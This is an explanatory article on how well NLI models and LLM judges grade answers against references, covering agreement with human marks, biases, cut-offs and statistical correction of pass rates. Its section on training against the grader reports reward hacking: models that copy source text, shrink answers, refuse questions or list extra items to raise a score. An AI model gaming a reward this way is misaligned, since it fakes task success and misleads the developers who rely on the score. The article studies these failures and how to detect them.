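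This can be true despite the results on numbers and negation, because Chen and Eger only tested which of two texts scored higher. If the paraphrase scores 0.9 and the false copy 0.7, the measure passes their test, but a grader with a cut-off of 0.5 would accept both. The random numbers they substituted were also often far from the originals. On ordinary translations, the NLI measures correlated less well with human ratings than BERTScore did (about 0.45 versus 0.62). Chen and Eger's results are better seen as evidence that NLI catches certain errors than as proof that it grades well overall.

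### People disagree about entailment too

Some of a model's apparent mistakes are on pairs that careful people would disagree about. Proebsting and Poliak checked 300 SNLI pairs themselves and agreed with 93% of the official labels, but with only 87% of the entailment labels. Models now score above 90% on SNLI. At that level, a higher score may mean that a model has learned the annotators' habits rather than become better at inference.

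Chen, Malaviya and colleagues looked for a cause of the disagreement in ChaosNLI, a collection of text pairs, each labelled by 100 people. In nearly half of the 1,000 pairs they examined, it wasn't clear whether the two texts described the same thing. They argue that this explains part of the disagreement, especially between "contradiction" and "neutral". However, in their own correlations, people separated those two labels more cleanly in the ambiguous pairs than in the clear ones, so the explanation is plausible but unproven.

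*Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) calls taking the majority label "entailment by democracy" and points out that a model can score well by copying the reasoning errors that most people make. For example, most readers might accept that if a bridge fell in a wind, it was too weak to withstand the force of the wind, but an engineer marking an answer about flutter wouldn't accept that inference.

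Grading is often less contentious than NLI in general. Balamurali and Cheng's annotators, who only had to decide whether an answer matched the reference, usually agreed on more than 95% of cases. If a pair is still doubtful, the examiner should write down a ruling and apply it to every answer. The quality of the test labels limits how accurate anyone can show an NLI model to be.

### Training a model against the grader

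All these error rates come from answers that nobody had tailored to the grader. If a developer trains a model with the score as a reward, that model will tend to produce answers that the grader wrongly accepts.

An early experiment in *Factually Consistent Summarization via Reinforcement Learning with Textual Entailment Feedback* (Roit, Ferret and colleagues, 2023) rewarded a summariser when an NLI model judged that the article entailed its summary. The share of summaries that passed the NLI check rose from 64% to 95%, and the share that human raters found fully supported rose from 27% to 57%. The NLI model passed far too many summaries both before and after training, but the two figures rose by almost the same amount, so most of the improvement was probably real. The summaries also became shorter and took more of their words from the article. A penalty for drifting too far from the original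 model may have prevented worse side effects.

In *Copying Is Not Grounding*, Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) got poor results when they rewarded Qwen3.5-9B for the share of its sentences that the retrieved passages supported, which is in effect an addition check.

| Measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Supported sentences (the reward) | 87% | 99% |
| Text copied from the passages | 39% | 73% |
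| Average length in words | 74 | 14 |
| Exact match with known answers | 46% | 28% |

The model had learned that a copied sentence is nearly always supported and that a short answer contains little that could be wrong. Penalising copying led the model to decline to answer 65% of the questions instead. It worked better to give credit only for supported sentences that the model had written itself and that added information beyond the question. In the median case, this cut the error rate of such sentences by 38%.

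Rewarding coverage encourages different tricks. In *AffectGPT-RL* (2026), a model that names the emotions in a video began listing many emotions because each extra word was another chance to match the reference. *ACTG-ARL* (2025) gives an example of a one-sentence "abstract" that scored 8 out of 8 because it mentioned every item on the checklist.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, studied this with LLM judges that checked answers point by point. They measured the share of points newly credited to a model during training that three stronger judges all rejected. With GPT-4o mini as the grader, this share rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions as training went on. With a stronger grader it stayed between 15% and 21%. Both graders made the same kinds of mistake: accepting a point with several parts when the answer covered only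 some of them, treating something the answer only implied as if it were stated, and accepting a statement on the right topic that didn't make the point.

The stronger grader still left some problems. Judges who used the list of points preferred the trained model, but judges who saw no list preferred the original. The trained model covered more points but became less accurate and less concise.

A developer who trains on an entailment score should measure progress with a different grader and with key points not used in training. Answer length, copying and refusals are also worth tracking, since they can change long before anyone notices a problem in the score.

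### A set of edited answers to run

The examiner can check for most of these mistakes by editing one correct answer. Here the starting answer is "The first Tacoma Narrows Bridge collapsed on 7 November 1940 because of aeroelastic flutter." The table gives the labels a careful reader would choose in the coverage check for the date (K1), the cause (K3) and the absence of deaths (K4).

| Edit | What the answer now says | K1 | K3 | K4 |
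|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | As above | entailment | entailment | neutral |
| Paraphrase | Aeroelastic flutter destroyed the original bridge over the Tacoma Narrows on November 7th, 1940. | entailment | entailment | neutral |
| Flipped negation | … collapsed on 7 November 1940, but not because of aeroelastic flutter. | entailment | contradiction | neutral |
| Changed number | … collapsed on 17 November 1940 because of aeroelastic flutter. | contradiction | entailment | neutral |
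| Added falsehood, on the list | … because of aeroelastic flutter, and twelve people died. | entailment | entailment | contradiction |
| Added falsehood, not on the list | … because of aeroelastic flutter. It was built entirely of wood. | entailment | entailment | neutral |
| Hedge | … collapsed on 7 November 1940, possibly because of aeroelastic flutter. | entailment | neutral | neutral |
| Different event | The Tay Bridge collapsed in a storm on 28 December 1879, and everyone on the train crossing it died. | neutral | neutral | neutral |

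The false claim about wood doesn't change any of the labels because it doesn't conflict with any key point. Only the addition check can flag it, with the label "neutral".

The test should include paraphrases, because a grader that rejected everything would still catch every false edit. The examiner should look at the scores as well as the labels. If the paraphrase scores only slightly higher than the version with the wrong date, a small change in the cut-off could reverse the result.

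One question can reveal a serious fault but can't show how often it happens. Twenty questions give 20 examples of each type of edit. The results for each type should stay separate, because good performance on paraphrases can hide poor performance on numbers. Even if the grader makes no mistakes on 20 changed numbers, its true error rate could be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence.

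## Choosing a grader and testing it against human marks

Edited answers can reveal a grader's faults, but measuring how often those faults occur requires real answers that people have marked. These are also the best basis for choosing a grader. The three main kinds of grader are a small NLI model, a large language model (LLM) prompted to judge entailment, and an LLM judge, which marks the answer directly.

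### A small NLI model against GPT-4o

The main evidence that a small NLI model can match an LLM judge comes from DIVER-QA, a set of 3,000 marked answers that Balamurali and Cheng released in November 2025. They took 120 questions from each of five collections, covering reading comprehension, quizzes, medical exams and questions that require combining several facts. Five language models, from the small Phi-3-mini to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, answered all 600 questions. Three people judged whether each answer matched the reference, and the majority vote set the mark.

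The NLI model ran the coverage check with a template that put the question before both texts. In a second version, Balamurali and Cheng added a flag that is 1 if the reference appears word for word in the answer and 0 if it doesn't. Logistic regression combines the two signals:

z = w₁ × P(entailment) + w₂ × flag

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

An answer passes if P(correct) is at least 0.5. They fitted the weights on 5,000 separate questions from HotpotQA, one of the five collections. The printed formula has no constant term, so with positive weights it would pass every answer, but the version they ran presumably had one.

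The flag is meant to catch facts that the NLI model misses in a wordy answer. It can also mislead, because "It was Lyon, not Paris" contains "Paris".

The table shows how the graders did. The two middle columns are calculated here from the paper's accuracy and F1 scores, which imply that people accepted about 73% of the answers.

| Grader | Accuracy | Correct answers passed | Wrong answers failed | MCC |
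|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token F1 | 28.5% | 2% | 100% | 0.07 |
| Llama-3.1-8B as judge | 56.2% | 63% | 37% | 0.00 |
| BEM, a classifier trained to compare answers | 82.3% | 87% | 68% | 0.55 |
| NLI model | 83.6% | 81% | 91% | 0.65 |
| GPT-4o as judge | 83.6% | 82% | 87% | 0.64 |
| NLI model with the flag | 84.5% | 83% | 88% | 0.66 |

The last three score almost the same. The flag's advantage of 0.9 points comes to 28 answers out of 3,000, and the flag also made the NLI model pass a few more wrong answers.

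Llama-3.1-8B passed 63% of the correct answers and 63% of the wrong ones, so its verdicts didn't distinguish between them. Balamurali and Cheng attribute this to the output format, which required both LLM judges to reply with a single 0 or 1 without reasoning first. GPT-4o could still grade answers in this format, but it might have done better with room to reason, so the comparison is a bit unfair to LLM judges.

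The 84.5% accuracy in the main table is the number to use. The abstract, introduction and conclusion give 89.9% for both the NLI method and GPT-4o, but the paper doesn't explain where this number comes from. The NLI model with the flag scored between 82.7% and 86.5% on individual answering models, so 89.9% isn't its best result for any one of them. Leaving out the medical questions, which were the hardest, would raise its overall accuracy only to between 87% and 89%.

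Balamurali and Cheng acknowledge that their method misses partly correct answers and answers that take several steps. DIVER-QA can't measure how serious this problem is, because its annotators could only mark an answer right or wrong.

### Why accuracy can mislead

A grader that passed every answer in DIVER-QA would be 73% accurate, well ahead of Llama-3.1-8B. Accuracy becomes more misleading as the systems being graded improve. If 90 of 100 answers are correct, a grader that passes everything is 90% accurate. A grader that passes 81 of the 90 correct answers and fails 9 of the 10 wrong ones is also 90% accurate, but only this second grader is useful.

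The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) separates them. Let TP be the number of correct answers passed, TN wrong answers failed, FP wrong answers passed and FN correct answers failed. Then

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)]

The result is 1 for a perfect grader, 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth, and −1 for one that is always wrong. The second grader above gets 0.62. For the first, the formula gives zero divided by zero, which by convention counts as 0.

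MCC has its own weakness when nearly all the answers are correct. On one of the five collections, two of the DIVER-QA annotators agreed on all 120 of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers, yet their MCC was 0 because they gave every answer the same mark. It's safest to report the share of correct answers passed and the share of wrong answers failed alongside any single score.

### What current models do as judges

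GPT-4o dates from 2024 and is no longer a good guide to what an LLM judge can do. Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026) report a more recent test in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*. Three small language models answered the same 300 questions, and a person marked all 900 answers for factual correctness. Seven LLM judges then marked them under different instructions. Under one prompt, the judges had to decide, in effect, whether the reference supported the answer. Under another, they were to fail an answer only if it contradicted the reference or made a false specific claim.

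They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The ranges below cover the three answering models.

| Grader | Kappa when asked about support | Kappa when asked about errors |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.02–0.31 | 0.62–0.78 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.19–0.53 | 0.63–0.77 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.69–0.74 | 0.71–0.76 |
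| Llama-3-8B | 0.23–0.37 | 0.22–0.47 |
| NLI model with 11 billion parameters | 0.03–0.05 | not applicable |

A second person who marked 300 of the answers had a kappa of 0.81 with the first.

The wording of the prompt mattered more than the choice between the two strongest judges. With the first prompt, GPT-5.4 failed 144 of the 147 correct answers from Mistral-7B, apparently mostly because they added true details missing from the short references. The second prompt cut this to 40. To check whether the second prompt did better only because it was better organised, Valjakka and colleagues also tested GPT-5-mini with a structured version of the first prompt and a terse version of the second. The structure made no detectable difference.

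The NLI model's very poor result has the same cause. It ran the addition check, and over 98% of its errors were correct answers that it marked wrong. The coverage check would probably have done much better, but it was not tested. Nobody seems to have compared a small NLI model running the coverage check with a 2026 frontier judge on the same answers.

Other recent tests have found high agreement between LLM judges and people. In *DocScope* (2026), a test of questions about long documents, Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 all agreed with people on about 97% of 150 answers. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) used GPT-5.6-Sol to sort answers into three grades, and the model matched human annotators on 90% to 93% of them. These questions differ from those in DIVER-QA, so the gap between 84% and 97% doesn't measure progress since GPT-4o. Still, a current frontier model with a clear criterion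 is probably the most accurate of the three kinds of grader for factual answers.

*LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues, 2026) compared human marks for university and school physics with marks from five models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. The rank correlation between the models' marks and human marks was above 0.6 on structured questions, but close to zero on 55 scripts of five essays each. Showing the models sample essays with their marks brought the average mark close to the human average, but didn't help them tell good essays from bad.

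### Leading a language model through the claims

A language model can also judge entailment step by step. *CLATTER* uses a single prompt to instruct the model to split a text into claims, search the source for evidence on each one, label each claim as entailed, contradicted or neutral, and then combine the labels. The paper compares this guided prompt with a plain one, in which the model judges only whether the text is consistent with the source. The table gives accuracy on three sets of machine-written text, with the plain prompt first and the guided one second.

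| Model | Claims from search engines | Long answers | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniCheck, a small trained checker | 60.2% | 55.6% | 66.2% |
| GPT-4o mini | 71.4% → 73.8% | 77.6% → 83.2% | 79.0% → 78.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 69.6% → 75.6% | 80.6% → 84.4% | 71.2% → 77.0% |
| o4-mini | 73.2% → 80.2% | 85.8% → 86.8% | 80.2% → 81.6% |

The four models trained to reason before answering gained 3.8 points on average, about twice as much as the four that weren't. All eight did better than MiniCheck on every set, even without guidance.

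When the researchers added the steps one at a time on a smaller sample, splitting alone lowered average accuracy from 74.1% to 73.3%, but separating "neutral" from "contradicted" raised it to 75.0%, and requiring evidence for each claim raised it to 76.4%. In a hand-checked sample, two of the reasoning models handled the evidence correctly for about 70% of claims with the plain prompt and 97% or more with the guided one. However, the guided prompt makes the output much longer for every text.

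This is an addition check. For the coverage check, the prompt should list the key points instead and ask for the words in the student's answer that support each one. Zhang (2026), in *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels*, tested which text to split. On questions from ASQA, whose references cover several readings of an ambiguous question, the judges had to separate complete answers from half-complete ones:

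| What the prompt asks for | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini Flash Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split the answer | 77.8% | 56.5% | 55.0% |
| Judge the answer as a whole | 85.0% | 72.0% | 69.8% |
| Split both | 90.0% | 80.3% | 75.5% |
| Split the reference | 97.5% | 93.3% | 86.8% |

Splitting the reference used 28% to 29% more tokens than judging the answer whole. The test suits this method unusually well because its complete answers were exact copies of the reference and its incomplete ones contained half the points. Splitting the reference came last for all three judges on 60 answers that Zhang marked by hand to a looser standard, which accepted some incomplete answers. So the method is good if the examiner requires every point in the reference, but poor if the reference contains more than a good answer needs.

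Asking about entailment made GPT-3.5's marks more accurate in Yao and Barbosa's tests, but with a stronger model the better reason to ask may be that it leaves a record of the marking. An NLI classifier can show which key points an answer missed, but not why it decided so. A language model can quote the words it relied on, and a program can then check that the quotation occurs in the answer. A fluent explanation without a quotation is harder to check and may not reflect how the model reached its verdict.

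### Cost and repeatability

Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues (2026), in *BERT-as-a-Judge*, trained a classifier with 210 million parameters to mark answers directly instead of judging entailment. It takes only about 200 milliseconds per answer on a laptop processor. On SQuAD-v2, a reading test, it marked 89.3% of answers correctly, compared with 81.1% for two language models of 12 and 14 billion parameters. On DROP, which requires some arithmetic, the better of the two language models scored 92.5% and the classifier 88.2%. The comparison favoured the classifier, because one large language model supplied both its million training labels and the labels for the test. But that model agreed with people on 97.5% of 3,212 human marks, so the labels were good. An examiner with many marked answers of one type should consider training a classifier like this rather than using a general NLI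 model.

The most expensive judge isn't always the best. In *DocScope*, Qwen3.6-Plus cost less than a quarter as much as Claude Opus 4.7 and agreed with people on one more answer out of 150.

An NLI model on the examiner's own computer should give the same result every time. Hosted language models often don't, even at a temperature of zero, the setting meant to remove randomness. In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari (2026) had four hosted models choose the better of two responses, ten times for each pair. Claude Haiku 4.5 changed 0.13% of its verdicts on one test, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed 5% to 10%. Checking an answer against a reference is usually more clear-cut than choosing between two good responses. In *Rubricon* (2026), GPT-5 mini checked responses against single criteria and reached the same verdict on 97.2% of them over eight runs.

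These changes mostly average out over many answers. When *ListQA* (2026) ran a judge five times with some randomness left on, 10% to 14% of the individual scores changed, but the overall score moved by less than 0.002 on a scale from 0 to 1. Running the judge several times and taking the majority therefore helps more when marking students than when comparing systems. A provider can also withdraw a model, as happened to an older Gemini version during Ayyagari's study, and then nobody can repeat the marking.

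### Biases of LLM judges

Judges that compare two responses can favour one because of its position, and many judges prefer longer responses or ones they wrote themselves. Marking one answer at a time against a reference removes the position bias but not the other two. In *Blind Men and the Elephant*, GPT-5.6-Sol gave all four systems slightly too much credit, by 2.0 percentage points for its own answers and 0.9 to 1.5 for the others. This fits a preference for its own answers, but the difference is too small to prove it.

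A more serious bias in marking is that a judge may rely on its own knowledge instead of the reference. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, replaced correct references with wrong ones and checked whether judges still followed them. For example, if the reference for a question about a goalkeeper names the wrong person, an answer giving that name should pass. With random replacements on science questions, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 98.5% to 49.8%. Neither examples nor more detailed instructions solved the problem for the judges that had it. GPT-5 lost at most 2.8 points on any of the four question sets.

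Current judges will therefore probably follow the reference, which doesn't help if the reference is wrong. When Yeadon and colleagues gave models false solutions to physics questions, the models' marks moved further from the human ones. An examiner whose judge follows the reference closely has to check the references more carefully.

Judges also differ in strictness. In *BLUEX v2* (2026), a test built from Brazilian university entrance exams, the judge erred mostly by crediting points that people didn't. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a test of legal questions, the judge was too strict and often failed answers that were right but not specific enough. Only testing can show whether a new judge will be too lenient or too strict.

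For most grading today, a mid-priced language model that checks key points and quotes its evidence is a sensible first choice. A small NLI model makes more sense when there are millions of answers, the answers can't leave the examiner's computer, or others must be able to reproduce the marks exactly. The rankings by Fan and colleagues suggest that the small model may lose little accuracy when it grades with key points.

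### Marking a sample by hand

The examiner should test the chosen grader on a random sample of real answers that includes every system. Two people should mark each answer independently, without seeing the grader's verdict or knowing which system wrote the answer. They should mark to the standard the final score is meant to measure. If that standard is factual correctness, markers who fail every unsupported detail will make a grader that does the same look accurate, even though some of those details may be true.

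The agreement between the two human markers puts a practical limit on how good the grader can look. In *BLUEX v2*, two reviewers had a kappa of 0.82 on 200 points, while the judge had 0.69 with one and 0.64 with the other, so it was clearly worse than a second person. Even in physics, the three markers in the study by Yeadon and colleagues gave the same mark to only 77% of 1,151 answers to school and textbook questions. If people disagree a lot, the examiner should rewrite the marking instructions before blaming the grader.

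Adding more model judges can't replace the human marks. In *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro all agreed on 81.5% of criteria, but they could share the same mistakes. Repeatable marks can also be wrong. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) describes two small judges whose marks were highly repeatable but only weakly correlated with a human panel's.

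For marks on a scale, the examiner should check the order of the answers as well as the average mark. Yeadon and colleagues give the example of five essays worth 12, 14, 16, 18 and 20. A marker who gives the same marks in reverse gets the average and spread exactly right but ranks the worst essay first.

### Setting the cut-off

The usual cut-off of 0.5 is a convention, so the examiner should choose a cut-off using one part of the hand-marked sample and measure the errors on the rest. A cut-off usually performs better on the answers used to choose it than on new ones. For ROUGE-L, a word-overlap score, Valjakka and colleagues got a kappa of 0.40 on Llama-3-8B's answers when they chose and tested the cut-off on the same answers, but 0.35 when they tested it on different ones. All the answers to one question should go into the same part of the sample, since they share a reference and tend to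 cause the same errors.

An extreme best cut-off suggests that the grader is making the wrong comparison. For the 11-billion-parameter NLI model, the best cut-off was 0.01, the lowest value tested above zero, and kappa still reached only 0.22 to 0.40.

As with the edited answers, the results should give a separate error rate for each type of answer, such as complete, partly correct, correct with extra detail, hedged and wrong. They should also give error rates for each system, because systems differ in how often they produce each type.

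Small groups limit how precise these figures can be. If 73% of 300 answers are correct, only 81 are wrong. A grader that marks 73 of those 81 as wrong has a measured rate of 90%, but the true rate could be anywhere from about 82% to 95%.

### Correcting the pass rate

A grader's errors also distort the overall pass rate. In *Beyond Case Law*, the judge passed 62% of GPT-4o's answers, while people accepted 72%. The judge failed 15% of the correct answers but passed only 3% of the wrong ones, so the two kinds of error didn't cancel out.

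If the error rates are known, the examiner can undo the distortion. Let θ be the true share of correct answers, s the share of correct answers that the grader passes and f the share of wrong answers that it fails. The observed pass rate p is made up of correct answers that passed and wrong answers that passed:

p = sθ + (1 − f)(1 − θ)

Solving for θ gives

θ = (p + f − 1) / (s + f − 1)

Suppose a grader passes 62% of answers, and the hand-marked sample shows that it passes 85% of correct answers and fails 90% of wrong ones. Then

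θ = (0.62 + 0.90 − 1) / (0.85 + 0.90 − 1) = 0.52 / 0.75 ≈ 69%

Lee, Zeng and colleagues recommend this formula in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025). Epidemiologists have used it since 1978 to correct for imperfect medical tests. The denominator, which *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) calls the discrimination gap, has to be well above zero. For Llama-3.1-8B in DIVER-QA it was about 0.005, so no correction could have made its pass rate reliable.

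The corrected figure is less certain than the raw one, because s and f are themselves estimates. If the grader marked n answers and the hand-marked sample has m₁ correct and m₀ wrong ones, the standard error is approximately

√[p(1 − p)/n + θ²s(1 − s)/m₁ + (1 − θ)²f(1 − f)/m₀] / (s + f − 1)

With 1,000 machine-marked answers and 100 hand-marked ones of each kind, the standard error is 0.041, so the 95% interval runs from about 61% to 77%. Without the correction, the interval would be 59% to 65%, which excludes the best estimate.

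At these error rates, it is better to ignore the grader. Marking 200 randomly chosen answers by hand gives the pass rate to within about 6 points, while the corrected figure is accurate to within about 8. Lee, Zeng and colleagues calculate that, if s and f are equal and there is no limit on machine-marked answers, a grader is worth using only if both are above about 85%. At 90%, it helps as long as the true pass rate is between 17% and 83%. They tested seven judges on Chatbot Arena, where people choose the better of two responses, and none was good enough, though Claude Opus 4.6 came close. Even GPT-4.1-mini was good enough on AlpacaEval, which is an easier test.

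The correction assumes that the human marks are right and that s and f are the same for the new answers as for the hand-marked ones. Unlike simpler methods, such as adding the average gap between human and machine marks to the pass rate, it allows the share of correct answers to differ between the two sets. But the grader's error rates often change from one system to another. In the data from Valjakka and colleagues, GPT-5.4 with the better prompt failed 9% of the correct answers from Gemma-2-9B and 27% of those from Mistral-7B. Of all Mistral's answers, 49% were correct, but the grader passed only 41%. Correcting that 41% with the error rates measured on Gemma's answers gives 35%, which is further from 49% than the uncorrected figure. An examiner who wants to compare systems should therefore mark some answers from each one by hand.
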